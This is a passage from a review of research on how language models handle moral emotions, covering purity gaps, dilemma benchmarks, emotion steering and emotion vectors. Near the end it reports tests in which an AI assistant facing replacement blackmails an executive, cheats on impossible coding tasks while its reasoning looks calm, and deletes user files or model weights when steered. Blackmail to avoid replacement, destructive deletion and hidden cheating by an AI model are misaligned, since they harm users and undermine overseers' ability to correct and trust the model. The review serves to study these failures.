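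Two later studies suggest that the purity gap does not appear in every model. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave six chatbots 90 of the vignettes five times each. DeepSeek V-3 gave the sanctity cases an average rating of 2.92, Mistral 2.74 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.36. The human average was 2.81 on the full set, so DeepSeek was slightly harsher than people and Gemini was clearly more lenient. Loyalty again had the lowest ratings.

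Each chatbot also had to justify every rating in one sentence. An automated classifier assigned an average of 82% of the justifications for care and fairness cases to the intended foundation, but only 22% to 40% of those for sanctity cases, depending on the model. Mistral had the 22% figure, even though it condemned sanctity violations about as strongly as people do. The classifier relied heavily on keywords, which may explain some of the shortfall. If the result is right, models can condemn a purity violation for stated reasons that have little to do with purity. People do something similar when they cite the risk of birth defects to explain their verdict on Julie and Mark. We can't assume in either case that the stated reason produced the verdict.

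Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models choose which of two violations was worse. They sorted the vignettes into six sets by severity and presented every pair in both orders. When they averaged all the choices, four of the five models treated purity violations as serious, ranking sanctity second or third worst out of seven principles, behind physical harm and in some cases restrictions on liberty. All four ranked loyalty last.

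The average hid a lot of inconsistency, however. Sanctity's rank varied more across the individual sets than any other principle's, ranging from first to last. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether the choices formed a consistent ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, this reversal alone moved sanctity from second worst to least bad for Grok. Oliver and colleagues found that the chatbots' sanctity ratings were the most stable, but they repeated the same cases with the same wording. A model may judge the frozen chicken case the same way every time without having a settled view of how bad impurity is compared with other wrongs.

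Together, these studies give good evidence that many models underrate disloyalty and weaker evidence that they underrate impurity. The result for impurity depends on the model and on whether researchers ask for a rating, a comparison or a label.

### Where people disagree with one another

The vignettes describe clear violations that most people condemn. Everyday dilemmas are often less clear, and many involve somebody's feelings. A large source of these dilemmas is "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was to blame.

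Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 of these posts to seven models that are now several generations old. Each model was fairly consistent when asked again, but the models often disagreed with one another. Their pooled verdicts came close to the forum's consensus on blame. In one post, a woman refuses to buy a morning-after pill for her sister, who has social anxiety and is too embarrassed to ask for it in the store. The forum blamed the woman. Two models also blamed her, on the grounds that she should have shown more empathy. Two excused her, one on the grounds that facing fears would help her sister grow. Two found nobody at fault, and one blamed both sisters.

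In this example, nearly every model mentioned the sister's anxiety in its explanation, but the models gave it different weights. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also labeled the posts and explanations by six themes, including feelings, fairness, harm and honesty. The feelings label identifies texts that discuss feelings, but it cannot show whether a reader's own pity or anger led to a verdict, because a person can discuss the sister's anxiety calmly or condemn the woman angrily without mentioning feelings.

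In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) looked at how verdicts were divided as well as which verdict was most common. They rewrote posts from the same forum to make them less recognizable to models that might have seen them in training, and kept 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it, then compared the shares of "acceptable" answers. For the best single models, the average difference was 0.25, the gap there would be if 60% of people found an act acceptable and a model said so 85% of the time.

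The models' judgments were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models. We would expect part of this rise from any model that sticks to one answer. If 95% of people call an act wrong, a model that always says "wrong" is off by 0.05, but if only 55% do, it is off by 0.45. The models did somewhat better than that, but even the best ones often settled on a single verdict when people were divided.

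Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons that people and models gave into 60 values. Models rarely cited values that people don't, but they cited a much narrower range. The models' ten most-cited values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up only 35.2% of theirs. Nine of the ten values were the same in both lists. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

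Some people feel disgust or pity more easily than others, which could explain some of their disagreement. But the dataset has no emotion ratings to test this. People also disagree because of their experiences, loyalties or how they read the post, so the same pattern would appear even if emotion played no part.

### Three possible causes of a purity gap

When a model judges purity violations too leniently, the cause may be a lack of emotional information, the politics of the people whose judgments it learned from, or deliberate choices by its developers.

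*Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) reports an error a model made about assisted reproduction, involving conception between immediate family members, which the paper calls intuitively unacceptable in nearly all human moral frameworks. It suggests that such errors probably arise because models lack lived experience and moral sentiment. A person would likely have recoiled from the idea before checking any regulation. But a model could also make this mistake because it failed to work out who was related to whom, in which case disgust would not have helped.

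Kirgis found that the more capable models were further from people. This suggests that the gap doesn't come from missing information about what disgusts people. Human text is full of that information, so a gap caused by lacking it should shrink as models get better at predicting text. Work cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that researchers can identify the moral foundations from a model's internal activity, so the distinctions are present in some form.

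The clearest evidence that a model can have information without applying it concerns loyalty. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models predicted that people would report the crime less often the closer the relationship, and often gave loyalty as the reason. But when asked whether reporting was right, they nearly always said yes, whoever the culprit was. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to these moral verdicts than to their predictions about people. The models could therefore predict loyalty's effect on people, but gave it little weight in their own verdicts. Words about sanctity were too rare in the answers to analyze, so the study doesn't show whether models treat disgust the same way.

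The political explanation rests on the finding that liberals in the United States judge mainly by care and fairness, while conservatives give more equal weight to all the foundations. According to Fraser and colleagues, the people who labeled Delphi's training data were probably younger, better educated and more liberal than the US population. Developers also often keep only the majority label for each case, which removes minority views. For the input "Aborting a baby", an early version of Delphi answered "It's murder", and a later one answered "It's acceptable". Neither answer could represent both groups in a 2021 poll of Americans, in which 59% thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should not.

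This explanation fits the overall pattern better than a lack of disgust does. Kirgis found that models were too lenient about loyalty, authority and sanctity, and most of all about loyalty. Missing information about disgust might explain the result for sanctity, but not why models underrate an employee's disloyalty even more. The political and emotional explanations can overlap. If liberal annotators are less disgusted by some acts, or think that disgust is a poor reason to condemn, their politics would be the reason emotional information is missing.

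Developers may also have produced the gap, either on purpose or as a side effect of other aims. Yan and colleagues point out that developers concentrate on preventing harm and bias, and that sanctity is linked to religion and sexuality, topics on which developers may want models to be cautious. Kirgis found that models from the same company tended to be similar, as they would if each company's training guidelines had shaped them. He suggests that the loyalty gap may arise because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers reward.

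This kind of training can also make a model more likely to condemn an act. In Kirgis's data, models that were stricter about care tended to be stricter about sanctity too, which he attributes to companies' efforts to prevent toxic output. A model trained to avoid sexual content might condemn the man with the frozen chicken because of that training, and so agree with most people without having learned anything about their disgust.

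None of these studies followed a model through its training, so they cannot show how much each cause contributes. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would show whether the gap comes from its pretraining text or from fine-tuning. Developers could separate the effect of annotators' politics from that of company policy by having liberal and conservative annotators label the same answers under the same guidelines. The evidence on loyalty suggests that models have much of the relevant information but give it less weight than people do. The same explanation is plausible for disgust, but it is still a guess.

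## Experiments that add emotion to a model's prompt or activations

If models can identify what disgusts or angers people but give it little weight, adding emotion to a case should barely change their verdicts. Researchers can test this by adding emotion to a case that a model has already judged and asking for a new verdict.

It matters whose emotion these experiments add. Suppose a family eats its dog gleefully in one version of a story and in tears in another. The emotion belongs to the people being judged, and a reader may reasonably treat it as evidence of their character. But if a bad smell has disgusted the person judging them, her disgust is not evidence about the family. The experiments that induced disgust in people changed the judge's emotion, whereas studies of models have sometimes changed the judge's emotion and sometimes the emotion of the person being judged.

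### Emotion in the narrator's account

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Mohammad Saim and Tianyu Jiang added emotions to the person whose conduct the model was judging. They took 4,678 short first-person situations from "Am I the Asshole" on which people tend to disagree, such as buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. GPT-5.1 wrote two new versions of each, one with a positive emotion ("Feeling joy, I am buying...") and one with a negative emotion ("Feeling remorse, I am buying..."). Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. The table shows how far the average rating moved from the original.

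| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Negative emotion, leaving out remorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | −1.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | −0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | −0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | −0.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.37 |

Larger models' ratings generally shifted less on average. Gemini-3-Flash still often changed its rating of an individual situation, but the increases and decreases mostly canceled out. Its shifts had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

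Remorse raised ratings, which Saim and Jiang call paradoxical because remorse is unpleasant. The result is less puzzling if the models used the emotion as evidence about the narrator, since someone who feels remorse knows that the act may be wrong and is less likely to repeat it. One of the templates began "Out of [emotion]", so some of the new versions also changed the motive. Cutting off a relative out of compassion is morally different from doing so out of disgust, so a model that rated the two differently might be judging well.

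For comparison with the models, four people rated 100 of the situations. Their ratings averaged 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the models' systematic shifts, but four people are too few to establish this. With a negative emotion, one person's average fell by 0.26 and another's rose by 0.85. The gap between people and the newest models also looks modest. GPT-5.1's average shifts were about as small as the human ones, although negative emotions lowered its ratings and raised the human ones. Remorse raised ratings for all four people and for most models.

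Another test used sets of four claims about what someone deserves. In one set, the speaker expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner, and each claim gives a different reason. Two reasons are sensible (it is their anniversary, or her birthday) and two are not (his brother has died, or she cheated on him). The researchers added the same emotion to all four claims and checked whether this reversed which pair had the higher average rating. Negative emotions caused a reversal in 20% of sets for Llama-3.1-8B but only 3% for GPT-5.1.

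These reversals are hard to interpret. The measure counts any change of order, including one that corrects a model's original mistake. The study also didn't test the effect of adding an unemotional phrase, so some reversals might have occurred with any change of wording. And the instructions told models to consider how much the added emotion changed the acceptability of the act, which encouraged them to change their ratings.

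### Unpleasant experiences given to the judge

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, ran a test closer to the experiments with foul smells. They put a short story about "you" before each moral question. In an unpleasant one, you are waiting at a train station when a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve. In a neutral one, you brush out your hair after a party, and in a pleasant one, you have a slow Saturday breakfast. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from ordinary duties. They used 30 stories and 30 images, and the images had much weaker effects than the stories.

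Four models first responded to 687 dilemmas in which one option was clearly better, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The table shows each model's average probability of choosing the option that followed the moral rule at stake.

| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
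| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The largest drop was almost 30 percentage points, for Llama-3.2-3B, but a neutral story alone lowered the figure by about 20 points, so the unpleasant content accounts for only about 9 more. Qwen3-4B gives better evidence of an emotional effect, because neutral stories did not lower its figure and unpleasant ones lowered it by almost 13 points. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, barely changed.

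The models also judged other people's conduct. Qwen3-4B called 12% of 500 everyday acts wrong with no story, 17% after a neutral story and 33% after an unpleasant one. Early studies reported a similar effect in disgusted people. But on 250 longer posts from "Am I the Asshole", the share of the model's verdicts blaming the poster alone fell from 49% with no story to 12% after an unpleasant one. If the stories worked like a bad mood that makes a judge harsher, Qwen3-4B should have become harsher in both tests.

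Shaw and colleagues did not run the experiment on people. In the closest human studies, imagining or remembering something disgusting had almost no effect on people's judgments on average. Qwen3-4B's jump from 17% to 33% may therefore not match any human tendency, even a weaker one.

Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it, and its reasoning suggests one way the effect arises. After a story about a dirty roommate, its reasoning mentioned that the user might be in a bad mood and took this into account when predicting what the user would do. The question was "Which of the following would you do?", so the model may have been predicting the behavior of the character called "you". If so, the story was relevant evidence about that character, although the experimenters had meant it as an irrelevant influence on the model's own judgment.

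### Steering a model toward disgust

Researchers can also add emotion without changing the prompt, by *steering* the model. They add a chosen direction to its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the model, and see how the output changes. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared steering with prompts that told a model to pretend to feel an emotion.

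To find a direction for anger, they ran angry and neutral texts through the model and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart by their activations. They then added the direction to two layers as the model wrote its answer:

new activations = old activations + β × (direction / length of the direction)

Dividing each direction by its length makes them all the same size, so β alone sets the strength. The researchers mostly used Qwen3-4B, with β at 35.

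Prompting and steering affected both reasoning and choices differently. When a prompt asked a larger Qwen model to act afraid, it first noted that the user wanted it to pretend to be a frightened human, then worked out what such a person would choose. When steered toward fear, it wrote that it was shaking and lost track of the question. Even a mildly fearful prompt made Qwen3-4B reject almost every gamble. Steering made it gradually more cautious, and it still accepted more gambles when the expected payoff was higher.

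Tak and colleagues tested moral judgment with stories about harm, unfairness and impurity, including a version of the story about eating the family dog. The model rated how far it agreed that each act was wrong, deserved punishment and caused harm. Adding disgust, by prompt or by steering, made its condemnation harsher. The model still condemned acts more harshly when it rated them as more harmful, so the added disgust did not replace its assessment of harm.

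Incidental disgust seems to have little or no effect on people's moral judgments, so the model matches the early published experiments better than it matches people. Its training text probably includes many summaries of those experiments and fewer of the failed replications. In a bargaining game, sadness and disgust made most of the models tested by Tak and colleagues reject more unfair offers, as psychologists have reported of people. Tak and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, noting that the game is widely studied and its findings are well represented in training data.

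The stories in one study included the six from Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiments. The researchers altered the stories to make it harder for the model to rely on memory. But a model that doesn't recognize a particular story may still have learned the general claim that disgust makes people judge more harshly.

Models' responses seem biased toward published results. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), Cui, Li and Zhou reran 156 psychology experiments on three models. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects. The models often produced larger effects than people had, and produced significant effects in some experiments where the original researchers had found none.

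Models might instead learn to associate disgust with condemnation from ordinary text, without drawing on psychology papers, because people who write that something disgusts them are usually condemning it. Their disgust is integral, meaning that it is a reaction to the thing they condemn, but a model might extend the association to incidental disgust, which has an unrelated cause. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by adapting for models some psychology experiments whose results later failed to replicate. For example, they could tell a model that it has watched a disgusting film and then either washed its hands or not. If hand-washing made its verdicts milder, as in the original experiment but not in the larger replication, the model would probably be copying the psychology literature, because it is unlikely to have learned that effect from everyday writing.

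Even if steering a model toward disgust reliably increased its condemnation, that would not show that disgust in particular was responsible. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one direction for judging acts by rules and another for judging them by their effects on welfare. Steering with either direction moved the model's scores on both frameworks in the same way, because both directions mostly represented a shared request to apply some ethical framework. A disgust direction might likewise mostly represent general unpleasantness. Tak and colleagues can't rule this out because they compared disgust with a neutral condition. A better control would be to steer the model toward sadness or fear and check whether its condemnation rises just as much.

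The anger results suggest that such mixing happens. Angry people recommend less public assistance for people in financial trouble, but steering toward anger made Qwen3-4B recommend more. The researchers suspect that the steering direction combined anger at a person with outrage at injustice. If so, it partly steered the model toward something closer to indignation on behalf of the poor.

### Indignation and paying to punish

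People often show indignation by punishing someone who has wronged a stranger, even at their own expense. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, tested this with a game that lasted 60 rounds:

1. One player divides 30 points with another. The split is either equal or unfair to some degree, from 16:14 to 20:10.
2. An observer with 10 points sees the split and reports how pleasant and how intense their feelings are, each from −100 to +100.
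3. The observer can pay between 0 and 9 points, at a price set for that round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The other player gains nothing from this.
4. The observer reports their feelings again.

In the main study, 1,017 adults and 4,068 model "agents" played as observers. The agents were four models, each run once with each of 1,017 descriptions that matched the human participants' age, gender and questionnaire scores. This many runs provide precise estimates for those four models but little evidence about others. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo (January 2024 version) and o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (versions from January to May 2025). Developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

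All four models punished more often than people did. People became more willing to punish as the split became more unfair, whereas the models mostly accepted an equal split, punished a 16:14 split, and punished more unfair splits at about the same rate. Except for GPT-3.5, the models' reported feelings were also more closely linked to their choices than people's were. The correlation between pleasant feelings and punishment was −.73 for o3-mini and −.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −.19 for people.

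Liu and colleagues also ran the game without the questions about feelings, to test whether reporting emotions affects the decision. Asking about feelings roughly doubled the odds that people would punish. It had about the same effect on o3-mini, but multiplied the odds by more than 5 for DeepSeek-R1 and by even more for the other two models. If an observer punished in 20% of rounds without the questions, adding them would raise that rate to about 33% for a person and 58% for DeepSeek-R1.

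Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that an intermediate emotional state guides the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that a language model's own output becomes part of the text it continues, so a model that has just written "−80" for its feelings may choose to punish because that fits what it wrote. Asking about feelings also implies that they are relevant. As a control, the researchers had another group of people solve sums and mark the answers on the same grid, which did not make them punish more. They did not run this control on the models, so we can't tell how much of the models' change came from reporting an emotion and how much from having an extra step before the choice.

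The models also gave less weight to cost than people did. Liu and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each group's choices from the unfairness of the split, the price of punishing and the two emotion ratings. The price accounted for 31% of the prediction for people but only 11% to 28% for the models. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was more expensive. In people, negative feelings explained less of the link between unfairness and punishment as the price rose, as if people acted less on their anger when punishing was expensive. In o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, negative feelings explained more of the link as the price rose.

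Incentives, rather than emotion, may explain part of this difference. The human participants kept the points they did not spend, although 10 points were worth only a tenth of a yuan, while a model loses nothing by spending 9 points. A model might weigh costs differently if it were an agent with a real budget for its task. The ratings also cannot distinguish indignation from other emotions, because anger, disgust and sadness can all be strongly unpleasant.

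### Being sensitive to emotion without using it as people do

Most of these experiments show that adding emotional text to a model's prompt, or steering its activations toward an emotion, can change its moral verdicts or choices. The effects of text tend to be smaller in larger and newer models. For alignment, it matters more whether emotion changes a model's verdicts in the same cases as it changes people's, and by the same amount.

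Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested the effect of emotion that comes from the case itself. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone, such as whether to kill a gang leader to free hostages. An emotional version described the victims' suffering vividly, including their "terrified screams". Other versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule or made the victims the decision-maker's family.

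Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the emotional version had about the same effect, 10.5 points. People responded most to the family version (12.2 points) and least to the benefits (8.3), whereas most models responded most to the benefits. The human figures differ little for a survey of this size, so their order is uncertain.

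The researchers also checked whether the emotional details changed each model's judgments in the same dilemmas where they changed people's. The table compares these results with how often each model agreed with people about the original dilemmas.

| Model | Agreement on the original dilemmas | Correlation with people's shifts in the emotional versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 65% | .50 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 60% | .41 |
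| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | .20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45% | −.12 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 35% | .61 |

OpenHermes, an older and much smaller model than most of the others, agreed with people least often about the original dilemmas but followed their emotional shifts most closely. With only 20 dilemmas, correlations below about .45 could easily be due to chance, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a model that agrees with people about plain descriptions will also agree with them about vivid ones.

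A model that matches people's average response to a question may still respond differently from people when the question changes. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning, people's and models' answers changed in different ways, even for a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments. A model can thus reproduce a known effect in familiar wording but lose it in new cases, where developers most need to predict what the model will do.

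Steering experiments can't yet show that a model normally relies on emotion. Sauter and Schirmer made one Llama model more or less responsive to vivid suffering by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. They built this direction mainly from dilemmas in which the emotional version made the model more willing to break a rule, so it may represent willingness to break rules rather than emotion. Even if a direction represents disgust or compassion, adding it shows only that it can change verdicts. To find out whether the model uses the direction without steering, researchers would have to measure how strongly it is present while the model judges ordinary cases, then remove it and see which verdicts change.

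## What language models represent internally about emotion and morality

Before researchers can remove an emotion direction from a model, they have to find it and check that it represents the emotion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found and checked directions for 171 emotions in one of its own models. Other researchers have looked for the components that produce moral verdicts. Few studies combine the two lines of work, so we know a fair amount about each subject but little about how one affects the other.

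### How to extract an emotion direction

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built a direction, which they call an *emotion vector*, for each of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked in four steps:

1. The model writes short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. It writes 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion.
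2. The researchers run the stories back through the model and record its activations. They average these from the 50th token onward (a token is a word or part of a word), because by then the emotion should be apparent.
3. They average over all the stories about one emotion and subtract the mean over all the emotions. This removes what the stories have in common, such as being short stories about people.
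4. They run emotionally neutral text through the model, find the directions in which its activations vary most, and remove those directions from the result.

Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers. If the guilt stories average (7, 6, 2) and all the stories together average (4, 2, 2), the difference is (3, 4, 0). If neutral texts differ mainly in the first number, perhaps because it tracks how formal a text is, step 4 sets that number to zero and leaves (0, 4, 0). Researchers then measure how active guilt is in a new text by how far the text's activations extend in this direction.

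Step 3 also helps with the problem that Tak and colleagues' disgust direction may have captured unpleasantness in general. Subtracting the mean over many pleasant and unpleasant emotions removes some of what emotions share, but related emotions such as disgust and contempt can still have similar vectors.

### What the vectors track

The vectors differ from one another much as people say emotions do. The main axis runs from fear and panic at one end to joy and optimism at the other. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on this axis correlated with their ratings of pleasantness at r = 0.81. A second axis correlated with arousal, the intensity of an emotion, at r = 0.66.

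Other models show similar results. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the analysis on two small open models and found correlations with pleasantness of 0.76 and 0.83. Earlier, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, located emotion representations in particular regions of several other models.

Being able to read an emotion from a model's activations doesn't show that the model represents more than vocabulary. A story about a desperate man may never use the word "desperate" but still mention arrest, unemployment and divorce, words that often appear near it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much word associations alone can predict. He gave each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text, then averaged the lists over each story,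 ignoring word order. This crude method picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

Sofroniew and colleagues have better evidence from prompts with nearly identical wording. In one, a user feels great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers. The user expressed no fear, so the vector must have reflected the danger of the situation. A similar test for morality would change one small detail in a story to turn an innocent meal into a disgusting one.

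The model represents the emotions of everyone in a conversation with the same vectors. At the end of a user's message, they mostly reflect the user's emotion, while at the marker that opens the model's reply, they predict the reply's emotional tone (r = 0.87). The researchers found no emotional state that persisted in the model's activations throughout a conversation, although the model can use information from earlier in the text. When a model judges the family that ate its dog, it might therefore use these vectors to represent the family's enjoyment at one point in the text and an onlooker's disgust at another. A researcher who measured only the vectors' average activation over the story could confuse the two.

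### Effects on choices and misbehavior

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect what the model does by having it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583.

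The researchers then steered the model while it read some of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, those that were more active for activities the model preferred also tended to raise scores more when added (r = 0.85).

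These are stated preferences about what to do, so in Malle's terms they are closer to moral decisions than to moral judgments. They also do not establish what the vectors represent. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that such experiments do not distinguish pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences, value judgments or role-play. Adding "hostile" might lower an activity's score because it marks the activity as bad, without involving anything like an emotion. If so, the experiment shows that the model avoids what it evaluates as bad, which even a rationalist would expect.

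Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes how the vectors affect misbehavior. In one test, an AI email assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Adding "desperate" also increased cheating on programming tasks with impossible requirements, while adding "calm" reduced it. In some cases the model cheated more after "desperate" steering even though its written reasoning still read as composed, so a lack of emotional language in a model's output is poor evidence that no emotion representation is influencing its behavior.

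Steering with a moderate amount of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but with a large amount the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. The vector also became active without steering when a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, lower-income users with "high-spending behavior". This resembles indignation, since the request would harm strangers rather than the model. The resemblance would be stronger if the vector also contributed to the model's objections, which researchers could test by removing it.

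The study has less on guilt. The "guilty" vector makes the words "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed" more likely, and it is active when a user feels terrible about forgetting their mother's birthday. The inclusion of "shame" suggests that the vector may not distinguish guilt (feeling bad about an act) from shame (feeling bad about oneself). In people, only guilt reliably leads to making amends. In its account of the misbehavior tests, Anthropic reports effects for "desperate", "calm", "angry" and "nervous", but not for "guilty". Lowering "nervous" increased blackmail, which suggests that a representation of hesitation can restrain a model. But an AI agent that has already deleted a user's files would also need something that prompts it to repair the damage.

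A related experiment suggests that strengthening a guilt-like representation could backfire. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a direction for pain from 25 open models, counting grief, humiliation and being forced to act against one's values as pain. The words it promotes include "guilt", "shame" and "worthless". Qwen 2.5 models steered or fine-tuned toward this direction chose buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without it. When one of these models had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. The direction mixes guilt with many other kinds of suffering, so strengthening guilt alone might have a different effect.

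Tagliabue and colleagues also found that the pain direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. A direction for negative emotion, built mainly from examples of anger and disgust, did the opposite. Haidt's first mark of a moral emotion is that people readily feel it even when they have no personal stake. The negative-emotion direction has a similar feature, though it also responds to suffering that nobody caused.

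Sofroniew and colleagues say that the emotion vectors may work quite differently from human emotions and do not imply that the model feels anything. Their study is good evidence for learned emotion representations, the second of the three meanings of "modeling moral emotions". It is only partial evidence that the model has an emotional state, even one that need not be conscious, because it does not establish whether the model's appraisal of an action activates an emotion vector that then changes its verdict on the action.

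### Whether moral verdicts have components of their own

If a model had components that worked only on moral questions, researchers could check whether emotion vectors feed into them. Liga, Yu and Magnini looked for such components in 14 open models in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026). They used *minimal pairs*, pairs of phrases that are identical except for the feature under test. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs whose category the raters confirmed.

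| Kind of pair | Number | Better / worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential (self-interest) | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (evidence) | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
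| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

Each model completed a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", or the same phrase without "morally". To score each phrase, the researchers added up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "right", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving words, such as "wrong". The gap between two versions' scores measures how strongly the model's word probabilities favor the better version. If comforting the child scores 0.5 and mocking the child scores −0.3, the gap is 0.8.

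Liga and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words into the word the model is processing. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on the worse version of a pair, replaced that head's output with its output from the better version, and checked how much the answer changed. An earlier search had picked out ten heads in each model that seemed to respond to morality, because their effects differed most between moral and neutral prompts. The researchers wanted to know whether these heads respond to moral content, to judgment by any standard, or just to the word "morally".

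They compared shares of the effect, so that pairs with large effects overall would not make every head look important. For example, the ten heads might account for 0.3 out of a total effect of 2 on a moral pair and 0.15 out of a total of 1 on an etiquette pair. Both shares are 15%, so the ratio is 1. Across all 14 models, the ratio of the moral share to the share on the four other standards was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The second figure is reliably below 1, but the researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference that small as negligible.

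The heads also contribute to the gap. Replacing their output with its average removed 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on the other standards when "morally" was present. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a set of moral test cases, removing the heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

One control suggests that the heads are involved even when no one's conduct is being judged. The heads had a smaller share on the descriptive pairs, but those pairs were all about things. To test whether the heads specialize in judging conduct, the researchers wrote 58 more pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic ones. With it, their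 share was about halfway between their share on those four kinds of pairs and their share on the descriptive pairs.

The heads therefore seem to belong to a general system for telling good from bad, especially where people are concerned. That system might overlap with the main axis of the emotion vectors, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. An overlap would make it hard to tell whether a model condemns an act because of an emotion or a plain evaluation, the ambiguity Williams identifies.

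### How models tell moral standards apart

Models can still distinguish moral matters from matters of manners. Liga and colleagues had 14 models complete phrases ending "is a matter of". For 81% to 92% of the pairs, each model gave the highest probability to the standard that the raters had chosen. The models can make such distinctions even when the acts are nearly the same. "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" is a moral matter, while the same phrase about your own seatbelt is a prudential one. On 23 pairs of phrases like these, a simple classifier using the models' activations identified the moral version 90% of the time.

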